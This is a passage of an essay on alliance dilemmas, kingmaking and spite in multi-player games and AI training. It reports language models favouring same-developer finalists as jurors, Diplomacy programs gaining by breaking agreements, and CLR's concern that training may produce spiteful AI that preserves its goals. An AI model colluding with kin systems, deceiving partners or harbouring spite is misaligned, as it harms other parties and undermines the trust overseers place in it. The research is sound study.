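Ben and Cat would each gain 8 points if they both attacked. But whatever Cat does, Ben is 2 points better off holding back, and the same is true of Cat. If each follows their own interest, nobody attacks, and Ann keeps her lead.

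This is an alliance dilemma. Hughes and colleagues test for one by holding the behaviour of all the other players fixed and looking at the remaining game between two potential allies. Each ally must do better when both cooperate than when neither does, and better than when that ally cooperates alone. The motive for holding back is greed if an ally does better by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating with them, and fear if an ally does better by refusing than by being the only one who cooperates. Ben and Cat have both motives.

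To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues studied a family of three-player games in which each player chooses one of two actions, here called heads and tails. The rewards always add up to 1. If all three players choose the same action, each receives 1/3. Otherwise, the player who chose differently receives p for tails or q for heads, and the other two split the rest. The table shows the rewards of Ann, Ben and Cat, in that order, if Cat always plays heads.

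| Ann and Ben's choices | General rule | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tails | (1 − q)/2, (1 − q)/2, q | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Ann tails, Ben heads | p, (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ann heads, Ben tails | (1 − p)/2, p, (1 − p)/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Both heads | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In Matching, where p and q are both 0, the odd player loses. Ann and Ben can shut Cat out by both playing tails, but if only Ann does so, she is the one who gets nothing. Fear keeps them apart. In Odd One Out, where p and q are both 1, the odd player takes everything. Ann and Ben can each secure 1/3 by playing heads with Cat, but each is tempted to play tails and win outright. If both give in to this greed, Cat wins instead. (Hughes and colleagues print different values of p and q for these two games, but only the values given here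 produce the rules they describe.)

The prize schedule also affects alliances in the two games. Two allies can both succeed in Matching because it has a single loser, so their only difficulty is trusting each other. Odd One Out usually has a single winner, so allies also compete with each other.

Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 games at random, with p and q between 0 and 1. For each game, they tried 11 levels of randomness in the stubborn player's behaviour, and in 54% of the games at least one level put the other two players in an alliance dilemma. A direct calculation gives 5/9, or about 56%, because a dilemma arises when p and q are both above 1/3 or both below it. When both are above 1/3, the odd player has the advantage and greed is always part of the problem, while when both are below 1/3, the pair has the advantage and fear is always part of it.

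The result shows that an alliance dilemma can arise without unusual rewards. The 54% figure isn't an estimate of how many real free-for-alls contain one, because the sample covers only very small games and one player has to behave in a suitably stubborn way. Dilemmas were also more common when the stubborn player was more predictable.

### Learning agents without a way to make promises

Hughes and colleagues then let two agents learn by trial and error against a stubborn third. In Matching, unless the pair started out cooperating perfectly, they ended up playing the same action as the stubborn player and received 1/3 each, although they could have had 1/2. In Odd One Out, both always chose the opposite of the stubborn player's action and received nothing. If each had matched the stubborn player three-quarters of the time, they would have averaged 3/8.

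This follows from the rewards in the table. Suppose Ben plays tails with probability b in Matching. Ann's expected reward is b/2 from tails and b/2 + (1 − b)/3 from heads. Heads gives her a higher expected reward unless Ben is certain to play tails, so she learns to play heads more often, and Ben does the same. Neither agent takes into account that its own change makes cooperation less attractive to the other.

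A slightly richer game called Gifting produced the same failure. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to someone else or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a reward of 1, and tied players share it. If everyone throws away all their chips, the three tie with none and receive 1/3 each. If two players exchange chips instead, they receive 1/2 each and the third receives nothing. But a player who has just received a chip can do better by not giving one back.

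The trained agents gave away some chips at first, but soon they only threw them away. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one agent with a program that treated one of the others the way that agent treated it. That agent learned to give the program chips, and the two shared the win. An agent could therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that reliably reciprocated, but two learning agents could not establish this cooperation themselves.

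Gifting contains no attacks, but the exchange harms the third player as much as an attack would. Checking only for direct attacks in a free-for-all can therefore miss sabotage in which two agents ruin a third by helping each other.

### Contracts that make an alliance hold

The agents learned to cooperate once they could make binding promises. At each step, an agent could propose a contract that named a partner and the action each of them would take. If two agents proposed identical terms, the game forced both to comply. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two consistently shared the win. When all three could, their rewards fluctuated during training as they competed to be one of the pair. In 50 test games, agents that signed more contracts also tended to collect more chips.

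Most real agreements can be broken, so Hughes and colleagues also tested contracts backed by a penalty. An agent lost 1 point of reward if it didn't do what it had promised within six time steps. These contracts were harder to learn, because agents acted almost at random early in training and broke them so often that they would have learned never to sign any. The researchers avoided this by making agents propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. The agents first learned to sign contracts in which both sides threw chips away. Later they signed contracts to exchange chips, and pairs again began to win at the third player's expense. They exchanged less than under binding contracts, probably because they sometimes broke their promises.

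Contracts solved the problem only for the two allies. The total reward was 1 with or without contracts, and the excluded player's reward fell from 1/3 to nothing. Developers who give competing agents better ways to make promises may therefore also make it easier for those agents to gang up.

Later work tried contracts in Diplomacy, a much larger game in which players negotiate before secretly writing their moves. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, found that programs able to agree on joint plans did better than those that could not. When nothing forced the programs to keep their agreements, those that broke them had an advantage over honest ones. This advantage was much smaller when the honest programs punished partners who had broken a contract. An alliance may therefore hold without an outside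 enforcer if players can see who broke a promise and are willing to retaliate.

### How Diplomacy scoring affects the incentive to stop a leader

Seven players start a game of Diplomacy, and each controls a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, which support armies and fleets. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright. If nobody can reach 18, the survivors can agree to a draw, which tournaments score in different ways.

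Draw-size scoring divides the points equally among the survivors, however many centres each has. If four powers remain and 100 points are available, each gets 25. Sum-of-squares scoring divides the points in proportion to the square of each survivor's number of centres. Both rules give all the points to an outright winner. Sum-of-squares scoring is not a pure placement reward, because a player can score more without gaining a place.

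| Power | Centres | Draw-size score | Sum-of-squares score | Score if Austria wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 16 | 25 | 64.6 | 100 |
| England | 10 | 25 | 25.3 | 0 |
| France | 6 | 25 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Turkey | 2 | 25 | 1.0 | 0 |

Austria needs two more centres, and the other three can stop it only by working together. Under draw-size scoring, each of them loses 25 points if Austria wins, so Turkey, though tiny, has as much reason to resist as England. Under sum-of-squares scoring, Turkey would lose only one point.

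This difference affects how reliable an ally Turkey is. Suppose Turkey could take a centre from France, at the risk of weakening the defence against Austria. Under draw-size scoring, the extra centre is worth nothing, so Turkey should not accept any added risk. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the centre would raise Turkey's score in a draw from 1.0 to 2.3. If the defence would otherwise be certain to hold, Turkey would gain on average by taking the centre as long as the risk of an Austrian victory stayed below 56%.

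Draw-size scoring also weakens the alliance by rewarding the elimination of an ally. If England eliminates Turkey, each of the three survivors scores 33.3 instead of 25, including Austria and France, which did nothing. England and France therefore both have a reason to eliminate an ally once they think they can stop Austria from winning without it, and they gain on average if doing so creates less than a 25% risk of an Austrian win. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the effect depends on who captures Turkey's two centres. If England takes both, it gains 7.8 points, while Austria loses 5.9 and France loses 0.8 because their shares shrink as England's grows. Uninvolved rivals therefore can't free-ride on this attack.

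The scoring rules also affect how hard Austria tries to win. A victory is worth 75 points more to Austria than a draw under draw-size scoring, but only about 35 more under sum-of-squares. Under draw-size scoring, a failed attempt doesn't lower Austria's score if it survives and the number of survivors stays the same. Under sum-of-squares, every centre it loses in the attempt lowers its score. Draw-size scoring therefore encourages the leader to try to win, but also gives everyone else the strongest reason to prevent it.

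If a tournament counted only outright wins, a draw would be worth nothing. England might still keep resisting Austria in the hope of winning later, but Turkey, with two centres and almost no chance of winning, would lose very little by letting Austria win.

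## Players who cannot win but decide who does

If Turkey cannot win a game of Diplomacy, and Austria wins because Turkey stops resisting, Turkey has acted as a kingmaker. For games in which players take turns, *Player preferences in N-player games* (2018) describes such positions by listing the winners that the player to move can choose between.

In a three-player game, the label [2, 3] marks a position where the player to move can make either player 2 or player 3 the winner. If it is player 2's turn, player 2 will choose to win. If it is player 1's turn, player 1 is a kingmaker, who can't win but chooses who does, and we can't predict the winner by assuming that everyone plays for themselves. Programs like max-n rely on that assumption, so they need some other rule to break the tie, and that rule can change which moves look best earlier in the game.

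A simple example involves three gladiators, called Three, Four and Five after their strengths. On each turn, a gladiator must attack one of the others. The weaker of the two dies, and the survivor loses as much strength as the dead gladiator had. The last one alive wins.

| First fight | Survivor's remaining strength | Winner | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five and Four | 1 | Three | Five | Four |
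| Five and Three | 2 | Four | Five | Three |
| Four and Three | 1 | Five | Four | Three |

The survivor of the first fight has a strength of at most 2, while the gladiator who stayed out still has at least 3 and wins the second fight. The gladiator with the first turn has to fight, so it can't win, but it decides which of the other two wins by choosing whom to attack.

### Rewards in a lost position

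How a placement reward affects a kingmaker depends on whether any place below first is still undecided. Suppose a points game has reached its last move, with Ann on 30 points, Ben on 28, Cat on 15 and Dan on 13. Dan has to take 3 points off one of the others.

| Dan's target | Winner | Dan's place | Winner-take-all reward | Equal-step reward | Single-loser reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
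| Ben | Ann | Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | Ann | Third | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Under winner-take-all, Dan gets nothing whatever he does, so he is indifferent to whether he harms Ann or Ben. Under the other two schedules, he should attack Cat, the only rival he can overtake, as the targeting rule implies. Ann then wins because Dan attacks Cat instead of her. If Cat had 25 points instead of 15, Dan could not catch anyone, and he would be indifferent under all three schedules.

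This indifference also affects what a reinforcement-learning agent can learn. In Dan's position under winner-take-all, every action brings a reward of 0. Once the agent has learned to predict 0, no action does better or worse than predicted, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages an attack on Ann, however many times the agent reaches such positions.

An agent that can no longer win still has to act, and its choice may come from its behaviour before training or from chance. It may also carry over habits from positions where it could still win, because the same neural network usually chooses its moves in both cases. For example, an agent that has learned to attack the leader while it can still win will probably keep attacking the leader once it cannot. Two agents could therefore be equally good at winning but help different rivals win the games they lose.

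An agent with a very small chance of winning has a reason to prefer one action over another, but it may learn little more than an agent with no chance. Suppose Dan would win 0.5% of the time if he attacked Ann and 0.4% if he attacked Ben. He should attack Ann, but an agent in his position would have to try each option about 36,000 times before the measured difference was likely to be twice its standard error. Dan's choice might also change Ann's chance of winning by 50 percentage points.

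The scale of the rewards can matter too, because learning agents usually discount later rewards. In a four-player game, the zero-sum version of winner-take-all gives each loser −1/4 instead of 0. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each move, a loss 10 moves away counts as −0.226 and a loss 50 moves away counts as −0.151. An agent that cannot win then has a reason to prolong the game by holding back whichever rival is closest to winning, which it would not have if losers received 0.

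### Threatening to choose the winner

A weak player may be able to use this power before the end by telling a stronger one, "Attack me and I will hand the game to your rival." Suppose Ann and Ben each have a 45% chance of winning and Dan has 10%. If Ann cripples Dan, his 10% is split equally between her and Ben, giving each a 50% chance. But Dan may still be able to shift 20 percentage points from Ann to Ben. If Ann is certain that he will, attacking him lowers her chance from 45% to 30%. If she thinks he will either do this or do nothing, she should leave him alone if she thinks the probability of revenge is above 25%.

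Threats of revenge often lack credibility because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. Dan has nothing left to lose or gain, so he has no selfish reason to prefer revenge to forgiveness, or forgiveness to revenge. Ann has to predict his choice from his past behaviour or his temperament.

An agent trained only by its reward may struggle to develop a reliable habit of revenge. The habit would deter attacks, but when the time comes to take revenge, the agent receives a reward of 0 whether it does so or not. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the act itself, and the habit could fade as easily as it formed.

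Dan's threat also fails if he can still gain a place. In the points game, under an equal-step schedule, he would give up 1/3 by attacking Ann instead of Cat, so Ann has little to fear from him unless he values revenge for its own sake or expects to meet her again. Dan must also survive Ann's attack and know that she was responsible, so an attacker in a battle royale has a reason to finish off a wounded rival.

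A player who can't win can sometimes use a threat to gain a share of the prize. Suppose Ann is about to win, and Ben will win if someone stops her. Cat can't win, but she can stop Ann. The three can also agree to a draw and split the prize equally. Cat announces that she will stop Ann if Ann refuses the draw, and let Ann win if Ben refuses. Ben accepts, since he would otherwise get nothing. If Ann believes Cat, she accepts too, and Cat gets a third of the prize instead of nothing. But Ann would win the whole prize if she refused and Cat didn't stop her, so she should accept only if she thinks Cat is more than two-thirds likely to carry out the threat.

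### What people do when they can retaliate

*Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004; later published as *Sabotage in Corporate Contests*, 2007) tested whether the prospect of retaliation deters sabotage. The experiment placed 180 students in groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, players could first raise the cost of effort for one or both rivals. Everyone then chose an amount of effort, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner, with each player's chance equal to their share of the total effort. In unequal groups, "underdogs" started with 40% higher costs than "favourites".

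In half the groups, players learned only how many rivals had sabotaged each person. In the other half, they also learned who the saboteurs were. The table shows how often players sabotaged a rival when they had the chance.

| Group | Player | Saboteurs not identified | Saboteurs identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equals | Each player | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourites | 57.8% | 39.1% |
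| | Underdog | 49.5% | 43.2% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | Favourite | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| | Underdogs | 70.3% | 48.8% |

The model predicts that players who care only about money will sabotage both rivals every time, but the actual players in every group sabotaged considerably less than that. When they knew who was responsible, they were more likely to sabotage someone who had sabotaged them in the previous round than someone who hadn't. Overall, knowing who was responsible reduced sabotage in the unequal groups but not in groups of equals. The clear reductions came from the two players of the same type in each unequal group.

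Knowing who had sabotaged them also helped players direct their revenge. In groups with two favourites, a favourite who had been sabotaged by one unidentified rival sabotaged both rivals in the next round 46% of the time. When the saboteur was known, this fell to 21%, and sabotage of only one rival rose from 25% to 40%. Hiding saboteurs' identities can therefore lead players to take revenge on rivals who hadn't sabotaged them.

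Some victims also spent more on effort than the difference between the prizes. They would have earned more by making no effort, but their effort reduced their rivals' chances of winning. Harbring and colleagues suggest that this was another form of retaliation, although such behaviour was not typical.

Anyone could win by making some effort, so none of these players was a true kingmaker. The closest case was the lone underdog, who could help decide which of two favourites won. When saboteurs remained anonymous, these underdogs sabotaged favourites 49.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% for underdogs who faced only one favourite. They seem to have given up rather than used their influence. But they had to pay for sabotage, whereas a true kingmaker may be able to choose the winner for free.

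A credible threat of revenge can also fail to prevent the first attack. In *Vendettas* (2014), an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, two players competed for a prize, each with an initial probability of winning it. Contrary to the prediction based on self-interest, retaliation led to the worst possible outcome in two-thirds of cases, even when aggression brought no immediate gain. In the working version of the study, the figure was 60% to 80%, whether the players started with equal or unequal chances.

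Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that an organiser who wants to deter sabotage should make it visible and let players meet more than once, but be very careful about allowing retaliation that players can answer in turn. Nobody can respond to a kingmaker who acts on the last move of a single game, but if the same players meet again, the revenge can carry over into the next game.

### Eliminated language models that choose the winner

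In the television contest *Survivor*, eliminated contestants form a jury that picks the winner. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) adapts this idea for language models. Seven models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, they hold private conversations in pairs, make a public case for staying in the game and secretly vote to eliminate someone. The two finalists make a last appeal, and the five eliminated players choose between them. Players privately explain every vote, including the final one.

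These rules give every player a reason to fear kingmakers, since anyone a player helps to eliminate joins the jury. Murphy notes that aggressive play may help a player survive in the short run but risks alienating the jurors who will later choose the winner.

In the third round of a sample game from the paper, three of the five remaining players voted to eliminate a player labelled QSZX. All three said QSZX had talked too much about other players' alliances and too little about concrete behaviour. QSZX voted against XTFR because XTFR's pitch used almost the same phrases as another player's, which QSZX took as a sign of secret coordination. FDDZ gave a more openly strategic reason for voting against ZJLW, which was to break up a group targeting its ally QSZX.

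PXBB beat XTFR in the final. According to their closing appeals, XTFR had voted against four of the five jurors and PXBB against three. XTFR had also turned on ZJLW in the fifth round despite a pact they had made in the first, and it told the jury that this proved its fairness. We would expect PXBB to win if jurors punish players who voted against them, but one game can't establish that they do, and the paper's statistical analysis doesn't test for it.

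Murphy tested whether jurors favour finalists from their own developer. The dataset contains 999 games with 49 models, and the analysis covers 3,601 pairings of a juror and a finalist, all from finals between models from different developers. After adjusting for how popular each developer's finalists were, a juror was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from its own developer (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The table breaks this down by the finalist's developer.

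| Finalist's developer | Extra support from the same developer's models, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| Others | 3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Murphy describes the preference as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists, but only the OpenAI estimate is clearly above zero. Since the labels are anonymous, jurors may be more persuaded by arguments that resemble ones they would have written, rather than acting out of loyalty.

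The preference can affect who wins. If the other four jurors are each equally likely to choose either finalist, they split evenly 37.5% of the time, and the fifth juror decides the game. If that juror leans 8.3 percentage points toward one finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises by about 3 points.

But the jurors' preference can't explain most of the success of the strongest player, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. An average player reaches the final in two games out of seven. Even if all five jurors leaned towards such a player by 15.7 points, it would win about 78% of those finals and 22% of all games. GPT-5.5 must also have been good at avoiding elimination, although a similar preference may have helped it there.

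These results fit the idea that something other than reward guides a kingmaker's choice. They are only weak evidence, because Murphy did not explicitly reward any model for winning, including the finalists. A better test would train models on the outcome of the competition and then compare their votes before and after they lose their chance of winning.

### Fault or legitimate play

Game designers disagree about whether kingmaking is a problem. Critics object that a player who has fallen behind, often through weaker play, can choose the winner from two who have played better. The national tournament rules of the board game *Catan*, in which players trade resources freely, forbid players from intentionally giving another player the win.

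The designer Cole Wehrle, whose games include *Root*, defends kingmaking as a powerful way to tell stories. Players have to consider how they treat one another, because someone they betray early may later choose a different winner. He accepts that this conflicts with the usual idea of fairness but thinks the story can matter more. The result is also arguably fairer than it looks, because a winner who needs a kingmaker's support has had to avoid making enemies as well as play well.

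Whether kingmaking is objectionable depends on what the contest is for. A chess club that wants to find its best player has good reason to object if a member who can no longer win decides the title by helping a friend. In *Survivor*, winning over the players one has beaten is part of the skill being tested. Strong players also have a reason to spare weak ones who could later act as kingmakers, at least if they expect them to hold a grudge.

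The most direct remedy is to reward every place, so that a player who can't win still has something to play for. On Tenhou, for example, a mahjong player with no hope of first place still has a lot to lose by finishing last. But among the gladiators, this works only if Four goes first. Four finishes second by attacking Three and third by attacking Five, so it attacks Three, and Five wins. If Five goes first, it finishes second whomever it attacks, and if Three goes first, it finishes third whomever it attacks, so neither has a reason to prefer one target even when every place is rewarded.

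Rewarding every place also shifts harm to other players. In the points game, Cat loses a place because Dan is no longer indifferent. Weak players lose some protection too, because their threats of revenge are less believable when carrying them out would lower their own placing.

Other games hide the information that a kingmaker needs. In *Puerto Rico*, players conceal their victory points, so someone who is certain to lose may not know it and may keep trying to win. Concealment works less well against an attentive opponent, and an agent that records every move could often work out the totals. Hidden scores can also lead a player to attack the wrong rival. Adding luck keeps more players in contention until the end but makes the result a poorer guide to skill.

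A game can also remove players who have no chance left. Poker and *Risk* do this when players run out of chips or territory. Removal prevents them from choosing the winner, but it makes crippling a rival safer, because the victim can't take revenge. Banning deliberate kingmaking avoids this drawback but is hard to enforce, since a gift to a rival can look like a bad trade.

In a tournament, a player who has already qualified for the next round may be able to decide who else gets through. Unlike Dan under winner-take-all, this player has a reason to prefer one rival to another, because a weaker opponent will be easier to beat later. In football's World Cup, the last matches in each group kick off at the same time, so a team is less likely to know whether it will advance before it plays.

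Chess organisers also try to limit favours between compatriots. The Candidates Tournament, which selects a challenger for the world title, makes players from the same national federation meet in the first round, before either knows how much a favour would help. *Agent Island* could address jurors' preference for finalists from their own developer by excluding jurors who share a developer with either finalist. But eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so some finals would have very small juries.

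## Selection by relative performance and the willingness to harm at a cost

In all the contests so far, players wanted a high place because the rules rewarded it. Harming rivals can also benefit a player in games that give each player an absolute score and no prize for beating anyone, if the scores later determine which players survive. Animals face this kind of selection through natural selection, firms face it through bankruptcy, and agents face it when some developers train a population of them and copy the best ones.

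### How selection makes scores relative

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no new strategy can spread. The original definition assumed an infinite population. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the definition to finite populations, where harming others can help a strategy spread.

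Suppose N agents all use strategy s, and one of them switches to m. Let A be the mutant's payoff and B the average payoff of the other N − 1 agents. Strategy m spreads if A is larger than B, because it then does better than s on average. If the mutant had kept to s, A and B would have been equal. So s resists every mutant only if no alternative makes A − B positive, which means that s itself must maximise A − B when everyone else plays s. The surviving agents therefore behave as if they were maximising

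own payoff − average payoff of the others,

although no game ever paid them for that difference. In an infinite population, one agent can't noticeably change the others' average, so only its own payoff matters.

Consider an act that costs the actor 1 point and one victim 6.

| Agents in the population | Actor's loss | Fall in the others' average | Actor's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | +5 |
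| 4 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Such an act spreads only if the victim loses more than N − 1 times as much as the actor. N − 1 is also the divisor in the attacker's share among equal players. If the act took 6 points from every other agent instead of from only one, the actor's relative gain would be 5 points in a population of any size.

Attacking keeps its relative advantage as it becomes more common. If each attacker in a population of four picks a victim at random, attackers average 1 point more than non-attackers, however many attackers there are. When all four attack, each loses 1 point by attacking and an average of 6 from being attacked, which leaves it 7 points worse off than if nobody had attacked. An agent that stopped would lose only 6 on average, but the other three would lose only 5, so selection would remove the agent that stopped.

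The same arithmetic applies to withholding help. Suppose a favour earns the giver 1 point and the receiver 6. A giver who refuses loses 1 point and leaves the receiver 6 worse off, so refusal spreads in a population of four. If the favour were worth 12 to the receiver, refusal would spread in populations of up to twelve. Forber and Smead (2014) identified this paradox, in which making cooperation more beneficial can favour spite. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (2023) offers partial solutions, using models in which costs and benefits combine synergistically.

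*Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) examines this in two-player games where both sides have the same options. Subtracting the opponent's payoff from one's own turns any such game into a zero-sum game, even if the original rewarded cooperation. Schaffer's stable strategy is an equilibrium of this new game. A stable strategy may not exist, because the new game may resemble rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another. Where one exists, players who copy whoever did best often end up using it, so this kind of spite doesn't require anyone to understand the game or wish others ill.

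### Firms that sell too much

Economists have used Schaffer's condition to question the idea, associated with Milton Friedman, that only profit-maximising firms survive competition. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), Schaffer pointed out that a firm with market power can give up some profit and still gain on its competitors if they lose more.

One way to do this is to produce too much, which lowers the price for every firm in the market. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, calculated the result when N firms compare profits but only n of them sell in each market. For example, each market might have four firms, with a 1% rise in price reducing sales by 1%.

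| Firms compared | Stable profit margin, as a share of the price |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 40 | 23% |
| Infinitely many | 25% |

The last row shows the ordinary equilibrium, in which each firm maximises its own profit. When the four firms in a market are compared only with one another, they increase output until profit per unit is zero. Every row has the same number of firms per market, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the comparison group. By the same reasoning, if a hundred agents play two-player games with absolute scores, each has little reason to lower its own score to damage an opponent, because the opponent is only one of 99 others in the comparison.

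Ireland also questions whether other firms would copy one that loses money. Suppose a mutant firm makes −1, its only direct competitor makes −10, and two firms in another market make 2 each. The mutant beats the others' average of −2, so it meets Schaffer's condition for spreading, but the two profitable firms would have little reason to imitate it. If only firms that avoid a loss can attract imitators, this mutant does not spread. This requirement limits how much firms harm their rivals but does not remove the incentive to harm them, and in Ireland's example it leaves all firms making zero profit.

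Conflicts between neighbouring countries also involve small groups. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's condition to players who can either accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. Players with the preferences that survive reject some divisions that players with ordinary self-interest would accept.

### What biologists count as spite

Biologists approached the question through W. D. Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours an act if −C + RB is positive, where C is the cost to the actor, B the effect on the recipient and R the genetic relatedness between them. B is negative for a harmful act, so a costly attack can spread only if R is negative too. R can be negative because it measures how similar the recipient is to the actor relative to an average. If that average includes the actor, who is identical to itself, everyone else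 is slightly less similar than average. In a well-mixed population of N, their relatedness to the actor is −1/(N − 1). For the earlier act, the rule gives −1 + 6/(N − 1), which equals the relative gain in the first table.

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that this is not really spite. If the number of places in the next generation is fixed, then when the actor and the victim lose offspring, other offspring can take their places. Suppose the actor loses 1 surviving offspring and the victim loses 6 before the vacant places are filled, and all four animals in the population are equally likely to fill them.

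| | Direct effect | Share of the 7 freed places | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | −1 | +1.75 | +0.75 |
| Victim | −6 | +1.75 | −4.25 |
| Each uninvolved rival | 0 | +1.75 | +1.75 |

The attacker ends up with more surviving offspring than before, so Patel and colleagues call the act selfish, though here it is termed sabotage. The two uninvolved rivals gain even more. Selection still favours the attacker's strategy, because the victim uses the same strategy as the uninvolved rivals and its loss lowers that strategy's average.

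Small populations favour this kind of harm because the actor fills a larger share of the freed places. Local competition has the same effect in a large species. For example, male fig wasps compete for the females inside one fig, so a rival in the same fig matters far more than the many wasps elsewhere. Patel and colleagues also reanalysed a model in which animals deprive their neighbours by claiming larger territories than they need. In that model, the best territory size is inversely proportional to population size.

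An act is spiteful in their stricter sense only if the actor suffers a net loss and its relatives benefit enough to make up for it. This requires the actor to attack less related individuals and spare closer ones. However, *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024) presents a model in which organisms accept a loss now to degrade the environment for whoever lives there later. This behaviour can evolve without any recognition of relatives, even in local populations of 50. The model depends on lasting damage and limited movement between places, which many artificial contests lack.

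### Keeping the best agents of a population

In some training methods based on evolution, a developer lets a population of agents play, discards the worst performers and replaces them with altered copies of the best. Between rounds of selection, each agent may also learn from its own rewards. If those rewards are absolute scores, this learning gives the agent no reason to harm others at its own expense, but selection can still favour agents that cause such harm.

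How strongly it does so depends partly on how the developer chooses the survivors. Suppose four agents have 10 points each and one of them carries out the earlier act once, leaving it with 9 points, its victim with 4 and the other two with 10. The attacker is eliminated if the developer keeps only the top two, but survives if the developer removes only the worst agent. In a single game, selection can therefore favor the uninvolved rivals over the attacker.

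In a round robin, every agent plays every other, so an agent that attacks in all its matches spreads the damage across all its rivals. Suppose each match normally gives both sides 10 points, and each attack lowers the attacker's score by 1 and its opponent's by 6. With four agents, the attacker finishes on 27 points and the other three on 24 each, so it comes first. With seven, everyone has 54. With eleven, the attacker has 90 points and everyone else 94, so it comes last. A large population protects against attacks that also lower the attacker's own score, but only if developers compare all the agents together. If they divided a thousand agents into pools of four and kept the best from each pool, this attack would again be an advantage.

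Suppose two of eleven agents are copies of each other, and selection divides freed places equally, as in the animal example. If one copy attacks one of the other nine agents, it loses 1 place and gains 7/11, a net loss of 0.36. The other copy also gains 7/11, so the pair gains 0.27. Attacking can therefore spread even where it would leave a lone agent worse off, provided that copies can recognise and spare one another. Biologists call this spite in the strict sense, and developers who fill a population with copies of its best members may create the conditions for it.

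Selection can also act on agents after training, for instance when users switch to a competitor's product. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which populations of language models played a repeated cooperation game and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60%. The experiment did not measure attacks, but it suggests that agents' initial dispositions can matter as much as selection pressure.

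### Contests between submitted programs

Researchers often run round-robin tournaments to find good strategies for games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The organisers usually honour the programs with the highest total scores. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the Cooperative AI Foundation's proposal for avoiding spite in these contests, considers a version in which a program can occasionally remove 100 points from its opponent's score without losing any points itself and without the opponent detecting it. A program designed only to maximise its own score has no reason to do this, but one designed to rank highly should do it every time, even if it has to give up a few points of its own.

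Oesterheld expects the problem to be minor in simple prisoner's dilemma contests, where programs have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and to shrink as more programs enter. But if only two of a hundred programs have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum however many others take part.

Organisers could avoid the problem by paying entrants in proportion to their scores. Oesterheld thinks this is impractical, since it would reward people just for entering, and an entry fee to discourage them might bring the contest under gambling law. His alternative is the two-group design mentioned at the start. Suppose eight programs form two groups of four, A and B. Every program in A plays all four in B, and the organiser ranks each group separately. If a program in A gives up 1 point per match to take 6 from each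 opponent, it loses 4 points while the three programs it is ranked against lose none, so the attack can lower its rank but not raise it.

Splitting the entrants into two groups makes the ranking less accurate, because with 40 entrants each program faces 20 opponents instead of 39. (Oesterheld gives 19, but each group would have 20 members.) The loss of accuracy matters less in a large contest, where the incentive for spite is also weaker.

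Outsiders can also undo the separation. If the programs are public, anyone can run an ordinary round robin and publish the result. They might also compare the winners' scores across the two groups, a comparison that becomes more informative as the field grows. If doing well in these unofficial rankings brings prestige, entrants again have a reason to lower their opponents' scores. Organisers could publish only the order within each group, but then nobody could tell whether second place was close to first.

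The design also depends on matches producing an absolute score. In a battle royale where the score is the finishing place, a player still gains by eliminating others in its match, even if the final ranking compares it only with players in other matches. Separate rankings remove the incentive to harm rivals that the overall ranking creates, but not any incentive built into the game.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument

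In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote about spite in work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale suffering. They were concerned with the desire to harm others for its own sake, whether as a general taste for harm, a desire for revenge or hostility towards a particular group. An AI system with such a preference would have less reason to avoid conflict, because its opponent's losses would partly make up for its own. If it also worked to preserve its goals, the preference could outlast the training that produced it.

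Macé and colleagues propose four ways in which training could produce spite:

- If developers keep the agent with the highest score, harming others raises an agent's chance of survival, so a desire to harm is a direct route to success.
- A reputation for spite can make others give way. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each does better to swerve if the other is certain not to.
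- A system trained to imitate people may learn from examples of retaliation that didn't benefit the person retaliating.
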